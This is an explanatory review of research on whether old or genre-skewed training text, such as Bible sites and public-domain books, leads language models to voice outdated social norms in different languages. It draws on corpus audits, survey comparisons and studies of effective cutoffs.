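# Stale corpora and outdated social norms in language models across languages

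## Why the age of text might show in a model's values

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. People wrote that text at different times and for different purposes, and the mix varies by language. Social norms, meaning what a population approves of or expects, also change over time. If most of the text in a language comes from a period with other norms, or from kinds of writing that preserve older norms, a model may respond in that language with the values or writing style of an earlier generation. Researchers were describing this risk by 2021, but most direct measurements date from 2025 and 2026, and most of those measurements concern countries, not languages.

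The World Values Survey asks people whether they agree that "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer." Its interviewers have put many of the same questions to national samples in seven rounds since 1981. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) includes the statement in its test questions for language models, and *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) has a model play a respondent and pick an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The survey suits comparisons across languages because, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes, the latest round came in more than 50 translations, and returning countries reuse their earlier wording for repeated questions.

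A model may disagree with a statement in English but agree with it in a second language. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model can express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English. Such a split alone doesn't show that the model's answer is outdated, because most speakers of the second language may agree with the statement today. The answer is outdated only if it fits what those speakers told interviewers in an earlier survey wave better than what they say now. A split can also arise because the translation changes the question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which tested ten models in eleven languages, gives the example of a survey item on "having casual sex", which became sex with frequently changing partners in the German version and sex outside marriage in the Arabic version.

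### From text to model

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words from a corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. In post-training, developers train the base model further on instructions, example answers and ratings from people or other programs. This second stage produces the assistant that most people use.

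Besides the date of a text, its genre and register matter here. Genre is the kind of document, such as a news report, a scripture, an encyclopedia entry or a forum post. Register is the manner of writing that suits a situation, such as formal, colloquial, archaic or devotional. The two often go together, but a forum post can discuss scripture in slang.

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) argue in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* that every language model models the variety of language its corpus represents, even when nobody knows which variety that is. They define a variety by its writers' social background and the situation and period in which they wrote. If they are right, a model picks up the language of a period the same way it picks up a dialect, without anyone intending it.

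### A chain of five claims

"Old text gives a model old norms" sounds like one claim. For the version that concerns languages it is five:

1. The pretraining corpus in a given language is old, or consists largely of old-fashioned genres.
2. Norms among the speakers of that language have moved since people wrote the text.
3. The base model absorbs the older norms.
4. Post-training does not remove them.
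5. The effect is larger in some languages than in others.

Any of these can fail. If only the last one fails, models still lag behind society, but they lag equally in every language.

Corpus audits examine the age and genre of the text. They have to treat the two separately, because a sermon posted last year is new text but may still carry old norms. Repeated surveys show whether norms have changed (norm drift), and dated texts show whether writing changed with them. The cleanest evidence on whether models absorb the norms in their training text comes from period-trained models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. To study differences between languages, researchers need to ask one model the same questions in several languages and compare each set of answers with survey results from that language's speakers.

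Some evidence on absorption also comes from an early base model. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) asked a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had little post-training, to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The summaries turned Australia's firearm policy into a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for immigration control. More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English. The norms of a corpus can therefore appear in a model's summaries even when the source text expresses different ones. In these cases, though, the summaries shifted toward American views rather than toward the past.

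The claim about post-training is the hardest to settle by argument, since post-training could plausibly erase old norms, leave them alone or strengthen them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed several small open models through post-training and asked them 550 value-laden questions along the way. Most of the change in the models' stances came early in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations raised one model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and the stance had settled after about 9% of the training steps. The same model shifted toward support for immigration when it was fine-tuned on a synthetic set of tasks instead. The usual next step, training on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the models' stances little.

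That seems to count against the idea that old norms survive. But the researchers used only the English part of the conversations, and English examples may not change a norm that a model learned from text in another language. Post-training can also move models in different directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as whether to take off one's shoes in a host's home. Post-training made Meta's Llama model more likely to favor the preference and Mistral's model more likely to favor the norm.

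In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model partisan leanings of various strengths, using survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ, and then tried to train the leanings away. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an even mix of opinions brought every copy back to the middle. Training on pairs of answers with the same even mix left the leanings nearly unchanged. Because these leanings were installed during post-training, the result may not carry over to norms learned from the pretraining corpus. It does suggest that whether a leaning survives further training depends on the method as well as the data.

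### Where the idea comes from

The usual source is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of ever larger language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They argue that social movements deliberately create new norms and ways of talking. A model trained on text that stops at some date keeps the older, less inclusive understanding, and technology built on the model then reinforces it. They called this risk "value-lock".

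"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses Black Lives Matter as its main example of how a social movement changes what gets written. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also created and revised articles about earlier incidents. The date when someone wrote or last revised a text is therefore a better guide to its norms than the date of the event it describes.

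In their view, newer data would not solve the whole problem, because movements with little documentation or media attention hardly enter the text. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up, and they thought that fine-tuning would need carefully chosen data. They also described an opposing effect, in which text from the internet overrepresents younger people, who may be ahead of their society's norms.

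*Mind the Gap* (2021), a study of how models handle text written after their training period, also warned that models trained before the 2020 protests could produce outdated and biased language. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) discussed "value lock-in" and described a feedback loop in which people adopt a model's phrasing and publish text containing it, which later models then learn from. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a more everyday example: a model trained mostly on pre-pandemic text might still treat remote work as unprofessional. These arguments concern what could happen, and none of them explains why the problem should be worse in one language than in another.

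### A toy example

Half of a hypothetical corpus comes from 2000, when 20% of people accepted some practice, and half comes from 2020, when 60% did. If writers express the views of their time and a model reproduces the balance of opinion in its training text, it will answer 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40% when asked what share of people accept the practice. If acceptance rose steadily, 40% was the true figure in 2010, even though the corpus contains no text from that year.

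If a share *w* of the text is from 2000, the model's answer is 60 − 40*w* percent, which resembles the year 2020 − 20*w*. If a quarter of the text is from 2000, the answer is 50%, which resembles 2015.

A model's implied year is the year its answers resemble when the prompt names no date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, call it the "implicit anchor", and they and others have matched current models to survey years in this way. The toy model shows why an implied year summarizes a model's answers but doesn't date its training text. A corpus entirely from 2020 would give the same 40% if half of it came from a genre, say devotional writing, in which only 20% of authors accept the practice, so nobody could tell from the answer which of the two corpora the model was trained on.

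Real models may not reproduce the balance of opinion so faithfully. Liu and colleagues also trained models on answers that mixed two groups' majority views, varying one group's share from none to all. On the questions that the training covered, the models leaned toward the more common view more than the data did. Most of this exaggeration went away when the models reasoned before answering. The experiment concerned post-training data, but if pretraining works similarly, the toy model would answer less than 40%. If it answered 30%, its implied year would be 2005, even with the same corpus.

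The result also depends on whether the test compares whole response distributions or only the most common answers. A response distribution is the share of people who choose each answer, or the share that a model predicts. In the toy example, most people reject the practice in 2000 and most accept it in 2020, so a test that used only the most common answer would place the 40% model in 2000, not 2010. To measure how often this kind of scoring misleads, *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) paired older and newer results for the same survey question in the same country. In 68.2% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, the most common answer was the same in both years. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. The same case shows that "outdated" does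 not always mean "conservative", since a model whose answers matched 1996 opinion would show more opposition to army rule than the public does now.

### Reported norms, voiced values and register

Studies in this area measure different things under similar names. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a literature review, notes that researchers sometimes treat values as a match to a particular population and sometimes as a property of the model itself. The register in which a model writes should be distinguished from both.

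If a user asks what share of people in Egypt think that children suffer when their mother works, the model reports a norm, and a survey can show that its answer is wrong. If the user asks whether children do suffer, the model expresses a value as its own. That answer can't be checked against a correct one, only compared with the views of different populations. A user might also ask for a note to a colleague who is coming back from maternity leave. The note could treat her return as normal but still use forms of address that went out of fashion decades ago.

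A model can be current in one of these respects and out of date in another. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested whether models know a country's norms and whether they act on them. When given only the country's name, models picked the right norm in 75.6% to 87.3% of multiple-choice questions, but their free answers followed it in 58.2% to 74.5% of cases. Another study states its result in its title, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating Media in Local Languages* (2026). A model's accurate description of a country's norms is therefore weak evidence about what it will write for someone who lives there.

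The values a model voices are also hard to measure. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked about the importance of leisure without specifying a point of view, GPT-4 sometimes called it very important and sometimes said it was not important at all because an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. The researchers excluded such prompts from nearly all their analyses. Daryani and colleagues and Saha and colleagues avoid this problem by asking models to predict a country's answers, so their results concern reported norms.

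### The rival explanation

A model may give strange answers in a language other than English because it learned its values mainly from English text, not because its text in that language is old. It would then be applying the present-day values of English speakers. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five models, when prompted in English, gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model's command of a language does not guarantee that it represents the speakers' values, and they and others have tested this by prompting models in several languages. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found a pull toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany and Japan as well as the United States, so "English-language values" may be too narrow a label.

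In the toy example, whether the two explanations predict different answers depends on the views of English speakers. Speakers of the language now accept the practice at 60%, and the half-old corpus predicts an answer of 40%. If 80% of English speakers accept it, borrowed values predict 80%, so one explanation predicts an answer that is too low and the other an answer that is too high. If only 40% of English speakers accept it, both predict 40%, and the answer cannot distinguish them. The two influences could also operate together. A model halfway between 40% and 80% would answer 60%, which matches current speakers and would make the model appear up to date.

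## How old the text in each language's corpus is

The first claim in the chain, that the corpus in a given language is old, is hard to check directly. Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and downloads the pages it reaches, and few web pages carry a reliable record of when someone wrote them. Researchers have to estimate the text's age, and each method is prone to different errors.

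### Ways of dating a document

The most direct evidence of a text's age is the date that many web pages display or store in their code, and that news sites and blogs often include in the address. This date shows when the page was posted, which may be long after the text was written. *DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) gives the example of a page published in 2024 with text from 2001. A newspaper that puts its archive online can create thousands of such pages in a week. *AD3* (Ray, Dasgupta and Talukdar, 2019) says that most web documents have missing or untrustworthy timestamps.

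The crawl date is always available, because the crawler records it, and it gives the latest possible date for the text. A page downloaded in 2015 can't contain text from 2016, but it may contain text of any earlier age. The gap between writing and crawling depends on how soon crawlers find new pages. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) treats the date a search engine crawled a page as a fair estimate of its creation date, because search engines discover most new pages quickly. That reasoning doesn't apply to a corpus built from a few dozen snapshots of the web, since each snapshot includes old pages that are still online.

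A better estimate of a page's age comes from the date any crawler first found it, which *iCrawl* (2016) calls the inception date. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used this approach for C4, a cleaned English corpus made from a single crawl in April 2019. For a random sample of a million C4 addresses, the researchers looked up when the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages, had first indexed each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a long tail went back 10 to 20 years before the crawl. But the archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes reached a page many months after it appeared.

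Unlike a crawl date, a first-seen date can be wrong in both directions. Text looks newer than it is if the archive found the page late, and older than it is if the page's owner rewrote it at the same address. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how computers handle time in text, describes methods for handling these errors. One tool combines several signals, including the first tweet that linked to a page, and another method compares archived snapshots to date each part of a page separately.

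When no outside record of a text's date exists, a program can guess it from the wording. *Entities, Dates, and Languages* (2022) tried this with T0, a language model that follows written instructions, on historical texts in several languages. The median error was 30 years, and the guesses were slightly worse for French. That error may be tolerable for a historian sorting old newspapers, but it is longer than most web corpora have existed. Dating by wording also mistakes genre and register for age. For example, a sermon written today in an archaic register looks old.

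### Crawl dates in 41 languages

The widest multilingual data on crawl dates come from HPLT (High-Performance Language Technologies), a European academic project that turns web crawls into training corpora. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of about 30 trillion tokens (word pieces), a little under half of them in languages other than English. It draws on Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020 and on 57 snapshots from 2014 to 2025 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes its crawls for anyone to use. The project took every Common Crawl snapshot available since 2020 but only about half of the earlier ones, and this selection tilts the corpus toward recent crawls.

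Fedorova and colleagues sorted this release by crawl date to build DHPLT ("Diachronic HPLT"), a resource for studying how word meanings change. The earliest documents were crawled in 2011. The number of documents per year stays fairly low until 2017 and peaks in 2020 and 2024, and many languages have no documents from 2013. They chose three periods: 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and 2024. They kept a language if it had at least 500,000 documents in every period and HPLT had already trained a particular kind of model for it. 41 of the 198 languages met both criteria.

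From each period they drew a random million documents per language, or half a million where fewer than a million existed. The sample sizes, in millions of documents, are:

| Languages | 2011–2015 | 2020–2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian, Georgian | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Albanian, Estonian, Latvian, Macedonian, Tamil | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic, Bosnian, Bulgarian, Catalan, Chinese, Croatian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hungarian, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Lithuanian, Norwegian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Slovak, Slovenian, Spanish, Swedish, Thai, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | 1 | 1 | 1 |

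A "1" means that at least a million documents existed, and English has about 18 billion in the full release. The equal numbers in the English row come from the sampling rule and would be the same if nearly all English documents had a crawl date in 2024, so they don't show how the documents are distributed by age.

The Georgian and Armenian rows are a little more informative. Both languages had fewer than a million documents from the early period, at least a million from 2020–2021, and fewer than a million again from 2024. This could mean that they have a smaller share of recent text than English does. But the middle period covers two years and the last only one, and the table doesn't show how the English numbers changed between them. Fedorova and colleagues chart the full counts by crawl year for English and Georgian. Every document has a timestamp, so anyone could count the documents in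 the other languages by year too.

Even full counts would not be strictly comparable, because of how HPLT removes duplicates. Oepen and colleagues removed near-identical documents across all crawls in most languages, but only within each crawl in English, Russian and Chinese, where a global search would have taken too much computing. An English page that stayed online unchanged from 2014 to 2024 can therefore enter the corpus again with every crawl, each time with a later date, whereas a Georgian page would enter once, with a date that depends on which copy the program keeps. As a result, the English text could look newer than the Georgian text even if people wrote both in the same years.

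The selection rules also exclude many of the languages for which old text would be most worrying. The list includes no languages from sub-Saharan Africa and only Tamil from South Asia. Crawl dates are probably least informative for the smallest languages anyway, because in as many as 25 HPLT datasets more than half of the documents come from Bible sites, where a translation can be much older than the page it appears on.

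Crawl dates give some indication of when people wrote the text. As a check, Fedorova and colleagues found the words used in contexts most similar to those of "AI" in the English text from each period. In 2011–2015 the closest words included "multiplayer" and "NPCs", the computer-controlled characters in video games. In 2020–2021 they included "chatbots" and "robotics", and in 2024 "generative" and "ChatGPT". Spanish showed much the same sequence. The later crawls contained too few old pages to hide the change. But people suddenly wrote a great deal about artificial intelligence, and a norm that changes without much discussion might leave a much weaker trace in the same data.

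### Which date a model's knowledge matches

A corpus can include the latest text and still be mostly older text. Model makers usually state a single cutoff, the date at which their data ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) looked for the date that best fits a model's knowledge of a given source, which they called the effective cutoff. The models they tested are now old, but the method doesn't require access to the training data and still explains how models come to lag.

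It relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N actual tokens of the text probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Text that resembles the training data gets a lower score. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited English Wikipedia articles and collect the version of each that stood online in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
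2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and average the rest.
4. Find the month with the lowest average. That month is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, although the low point can be broad and is better understood as a range.

All monthly versions of an article, such as the one about Liverpool, cover the same subject, so a dip in perplexity points to the version that the model has learned best. News articles don't change after publication, so Cheng and colleagues instead used 500 different New York Times articles from each month.

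Three models trained on the Pile, an open corpus with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from that month, as expected. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from around the middle of 2019. A version of the Falcon model best fitted versions from January 2020, even though its makers had removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from the training data, because it had learned from copies of the articles on other sites. Larger models in the same family had the same effective cutoff as smaller ones.

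To find out why, the researchers searched nearly four trillion tokens of open training data for texts close to any version of the articles, and matched each text to the month whose version it most resembled. They found two causes.

One reason a corpus contains old text is that near-duplicates escape removal. Developers try to delete repeated documents, but their programs miss copies that differ in trivial ways, such as spacing or the numbering of citations. Old versions of an article have had more time to spread across the web, and each surviving copy gives them more weight. Another reason is that new crawls include old pages. A 2023 Common Crawl snapshot contains many versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and they outnumbered those from the official 2023 copy.

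Removing duplicates does not reliably fix an outdated corpus, because the effective cutoff depends on which copies remain and how often each appears. The Pile's makers deliberately included its Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats, the effective cutoff was earlier, because the older copies from web crawls now counted for more.

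This is good evidence that a model can lag behind its stated cutoff by years. It is only indirect evidence about norms, since most edits to a Wikipedia article change facts, and a model that has learned an old population figure hasn't necessarily learned old views. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a later benchmark, found that models often have several partial cutoffs, corresponding to different phases of training, rather than one effective date. A model could therefore have recent knowledge from one phase and older habits from another.

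Cheng and colleagues used only English text. Their method should transfer easily to other languages, because Wikipedia keeps the past versions of its articles in every language, and in their tests 100 articles gave nearly the same answer as 5,000. The main difficulty in a small language would probably be infrequent edits. If the 2018 and 2023 versions of the articles are almost identical, a model's perplexity won't differ enough between them to date its training text.

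### How English web text has changed

Old pages in a crawl matter more if web text changes substantially from year to year. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum tested in October 2026 whether it does, using three pretraining corpora: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three consist of filtered English pages from Common Crawl. The crawls begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025, depending on the corpus.

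The text moved steadily away from its 2013 state in almost every respect the researchers measured. Documents grew longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech shifted. They also converted each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and tracked the yearly average. Over the whole period, the average within one corpus moved by about the distance between DCLM and Nemotron-CC in 2013. Changes in the quality filters did not seem to explain the drift.

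Part of the drift comes from the crawler. The sharpest change in all three corpora was in 2017, when Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Someone who found different attitudes in text from before and after 2017 could easily mistake the effect of this wider coverage for a change in society. Text written by language models is another source of drift. Its estimated share was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply. A recent creation date is a weaker guide to current norms if a model trained on older text wrote the text.

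Thomas and colleagues then trained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each corpus and tested it on all the other years. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they compared every model with the one trained on the test year itself. If L(s,t) is the prediction error on year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t).

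The loss in performance was small when the training and test years were close, and it grew as they moved further apart. It was larger when models were trained on older text and tested on newer text than the reverse. Users face this larger loss because they apply a model to text written after its training.

The researchers relate the asymmetry to the fact that time runs in one direction. Some of it may have a more mechanical cause, because the years in this experiment are when pages were crawled, which can be long after they were written. A 2024 crawl contains many pages written before 2014, so the model trained on the later crawl was also trained on text from the earlier period, while the other model was trained on nothing from the later one. If this explains some of the asymmetry, the experiment also understates how much writing changed, because each "year" mixes text from that year with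 all the older text that was still online.

These results show that text from different crawl years is not interchangeable, which the rest of the argument depends on. They don't measure values, since a model can also predict recent text badly when it doesn't know new names and products.

### Corpora that add old text on purpose

Old text ends up in web crawls by accident, but some developers add it deliberately, often because the copyright on old books and newspapers has expired. The largest example is *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025), a collection of about two trillion tokens drawn entirely from public-domain and openly licensed material. Its biggest part, with 886 billion tokens, consists of digitized books and periodicals from libraries and archives. Many are from the 18th and 19th centuries, and some are older.

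The researchers give token counts for each language and, separately, for each collection of old books and newspapers. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of how much of each language's text is historical:

| Language | All text (billion tokens) | Public-domain books and newspapers (billion tokens) | Share | Stated dates of some of the collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 275 | 204 | 74% | mixed collection: before 1884 |
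| Italian | 25 | 18 | 74% | before 1884 |
| German | 112 | 76 | 68% | newspapers: 1794–1957 |
| Spanish | 47 | 23 | 50% | books: before 1884 |
| English | 969 | 479 | 49% | US newspapers: 1690–1963 |
| Polish | 12 | 5.9 | 49% | before 1884 |
| Dutch | 8.1 | 2.7 | 34% | before 1884 |
| Portuguese | 10 | 2.6 | 25% | before 1884 |
| Czech | 4.8 | 0.7 | 15% | before 1884 |
| Danish | 6.9 | 0.5 | 7% | before 1884 |

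These shares are approximate. The two sets of counts come from slightly different stages of processing, a program identified the languages, and the table leaves out collections that mix many languages, such as 21 billion tokens of European newspapers from 1618 to 1990. Some text outside the book and newspaper collections is old too, including the American court cases, which go back to 1658, and a set of trade documents from 1946 to 1996.

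The year 1884 comes from copyright terms, which in much of the world last for the author's life plus 70 years. Where Langlais and colleagues couldn't identify an author, they allowed another 70 years for the author to have lived after publication, and 2024 minus 140 is 1884. (One appendix gives the rule as publications "after 1884", but the arithmetic and the other descriptions support "before".) The rule removes most of the 20th century from several languages, leaving a corpus of very old books and very recent documents. As in the toy example, the implied year of such a corpus could fall in a decade from which it contains almost no text.

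In Common Corpus, the share of old text is largest in French, Italian and German, not in languages with little data, as one might expect. The share depends on who has digitized what, and French, Italian and German libraries have scanned enormous numbers of books and newspapers. Danish and Czech have much smaller historical shares, and much of their remaining text is probably European Union law and administration, which is recent but far from colloquial. The release has no separate historical collection for Japanese, Korean or Hindi.

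How much this matters for a particular model depends on the mix of its training data. A French model trained only on Common Corpus would learn mostly from historical text. In a model trained mainly on web pages, the same books might be a small part of the data, but most of their text would be new to the model. Langlais and colleagues compared their collection with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a web corpus, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. They present the old text as an advantage, saying that its style is richer than that of web pages and that researchers can use it to build historical models. They also filtered the public-domain material for toxic content, which may have removed some of the harshest older views but left milder ones and the old-fashioned prose.

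### Comparing age across languages

Each record in Common Corpus has a field for the document's creation date, when known. Researchers could use these dates to draw an age profile for each language. Most web corpora lack such a field, so comparisons between languages have to start from the sources of the crawls.

The clearest difference of this kind is in the second HPLT release. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) reports that Common Crawl made up less than a fifth of the raw data but supplied about 60% of the final text, nearly all of it from crawls since 2017. Chinese, Persian and a few smaller languages got more of their text from the Internet Archive, whose large crawls in this release stop in 2020. Most of their text therefore dates from about 2020 or earlier, while much of the text in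 other languages can be as recent as 2022 or 2023.

The gap of two or three years between languages is real, but it is small compared with the decades over which many norms change. It also depends heavily on how the developers clean their data. Before Burchell and colleagues removed duplicates and low-quality pages, 49 languages got more than 70% of their text from the Internet Archive, compared with only six afterwards. The third release used almost five times as much Common Crawl data and has probably narrowed the gap further.

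A crawl date shows only the latest a page could have been written, so it can't reveal the larger age differences that the hypothesis depends on. Suppose every document in two languages was crawled in 2024. In the first language, people use busy forums and news sites, and most pages are a few months old when crawled. In the second, most pages were posted in 2008 and haven't been updated since. The crawl dates are identical, but the typical text in the second language is about 16 years older. The toy corpus, half from 2000 and half from 2020, would also be counted as entirely from 2024 if it was crawled that year.

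Creation dates for individual documents would distinguish these cases. From the dates, a researcher could calculate the share of text from each year (*w* in the toy example) and an implied year for each language before testing a model, then check whether the model's answers match that year. Combined with genre labels, the dates would also show how much old-fashioned text is old and how much is new writing in a traditional form.

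A few thousand random pages per language would be enough to tell a corpus centered on 2010 from one centered on 2020, without labeling every HPLT document by hand, which Fedorova and colleagues ruled out. The pages could be dated from archived snapshots, as in the 2021 study of C4, and checked by readers of the language. The checking would matter most in languages that archives have covered thinly, where an old page is most likely to look new because it was first archived late.

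## Genre in the corpora and register in the output

A document's genre can make its language old even if someone posted it recently. A Bible translation that a church puts online this year may have the words and grammar of a century ago. A new translation may also keep archaic forms because many readers expect scripture to sound solemn. Every edition also describes the households, marriages and punishments of the ancient world.

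Because of its genre, a forum thread from 2010 may be closer to how people talk today than a sermon from 2024. The mix of genres in a corpus varies widely between languages.

### Bible and Wikipedia text in smaller languages

The broadest audit covers FineWeb2, a training corpus of about 5 billion web documents in languages other than English. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from April 2024. They count each pairing of a language with a script separately, so Arabic in Latin letters has its own entry. In 1,320 of the 1,868 pairs, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Bible sites account for most of this.

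To get these figures, the researchers counted how many documents each website supplied in each low-resource language. They averaged each site's share across languages to find recurring sites, and labeled the most common ones by hand. The list has 39 Bible-related sites and four from Wikipedia and its sister projects. They then calculated what fraction of each language's documents came from the listed sites.

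This method can miss religious text, since a local church's site in only one language wouldn't rank high in the averages. It can also count text that isn't scripture, because the list includes jw.org, the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, whose magazines cover a range of subjects. The language identifier, the program that labels each page's language, may also inflate the Bible's share. For many languages, its developers could find clean example text only in the Bible, so it may recognize a psalm more readily than a chat message in the same language. Penedo and colleagues give this as one reason for their result, along with a real shortage of other text online.

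Most of these languages have very little text of any kind. Only 203 of the 1,868 pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. So at least 678 of the 1,320 have more than 100, but the totals don't show whether any of them has more than 1,000. Few companies offer an assistant designed for a language with so little data, so the audit is better evidence of what a future model would learn than of what today's products are like.

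Bible sites are a large part of FineWeb2 mainly in lower-resource languages. The corpus has far more text in widely spoken languages such as Russian (699 million documents), Spanish (441 million) and Hindi (22 million). Some languages with tens of millions of speakers fall in between, such as Swahili with 1.2 million documents and Amharic with about 430,000.

The third HPLT release shows a similar pattern. Oepen and colleagues labeled its text by genre in 104 languages and found that news reports are usually the most common kind. In the larger European languages, text written to sell something is about as common as news or more so. Bible sites supply most of the documents in some HPLT datasets, mainly those for African languages. Genre shares also depend on how developers clean a corpus. Blogs and encyclopedia articles were the most common genres in the previous HPLT release, and Oepen and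 colleagues think more thorough removal of duplicates probably explains the change.

Wikipedia raises a different problem from scripture. Its articles are usually recent and formal, and many contain few opinions of any period. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran all the non-English editions through the kind of filter developers normally use on messy web text. It removed a large percentage of the collection, including repeated templates, placeholder articles and many articles written by bots. A model trained mostly on such pages could learn hardly any local norms, old or new, and might apply what it learned from other languages instead.

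### Religious text in African language technology

Researchers building tools for a language with little web text often choose religious books as data. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) examined 36 studies. Its latest version, based on searches in July 2026, found that most available datasets for these languages are either religious or very small.

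Nine of the 36 studies used Bible text paired with its English equivalent. One group took 20,000 Akan sentences from the Bible Society of Ghana's 2012 edition. Two other studies used JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness texts in about 300 languages, mostly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. Another drew much of its text from Seventh-day Adventist study books, which discuss contemporary life. Religious text therefore ranges from scripture to magazine prose, and only some of it is likely to sound archaic. Fourteen studies collected text from the web, and nine gathered it from volunteers or social media.

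The usual tests can hide the effect of this training text. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) points out that one group trained translation models for more than 1,000 languages on the Bible and tested them on other parts of it. A model could do well on that test and still translate a text message badly.

*Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes translation systems for Indigenous languages whose developers excluded the Bible because they feared religious bias and harmful output. They also noted that the Bible is so often available in these languages because colonizers spread Christianity. Excluding it often leaves much less text to train on, since the Bible is frequently among the largest texts in such a language.

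### Sorting web text by genre

Researchers can find most scripture with a list of websites. Elsewhere on the web, one site can host news, advertisements and a forum, so they use a classifier, a program that recognizes genre from the wording. People label several thousand documents by hand, and developers use these examples to fine-tune a multilingual language model, which then labels the rest. A page can get more than one label, because a recipe can also be an advertisement.

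Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the English Web*, tested whether a classifier could learn genres from English and recognize them in other languages. They had 48,452 labeled English documents and about 2,000 each in Finnish, French and Swedish. These are the results for their best multilingual model:

| Language of the test | Score after training on that language | Score after training on English only |
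|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 73 | 61 |
| French | 77 | 64 |
| Swedish | 83 | 69 |

The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when the classifier misses a genre and when it assigns one wrongly. Two trained people labeling the same documents had an agreement score of 78 in French and 84 in Swedish, so the classifiers trained on those languages did almost as well as people. Only about 150 labeled documents in French, 225 in Swedish and 400 in Finnish were enough to beat the classifier trained on English.

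The English-trained classifier mislabeled about half of the Finnish and French marketing pages as neutral information, so an audit that relied on it would understate how much of a corpus is advertising. The hand-labeled samples suggest that the mix of genres differs between languages. Marketing text made up 3% of the English documents and 24% of the French ones, while opinion writing made up 16% of the English and 6% of the French. Repo and colleagues warn that such gaps may come from how the samples were compiled.

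Genres may be recognizable in many more languages. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (Li, Dunn and Nini, 2022) compared tweets with Wikipedia articles by counting the most frequent short sequences of words or letters in each. The two kinds of text differed in a consistent way across all 60 languages. But tweets and encyclopedia articles are very different, so the result doesn't show whether a program could separate, say, a sermon from a political speech in all those languages.

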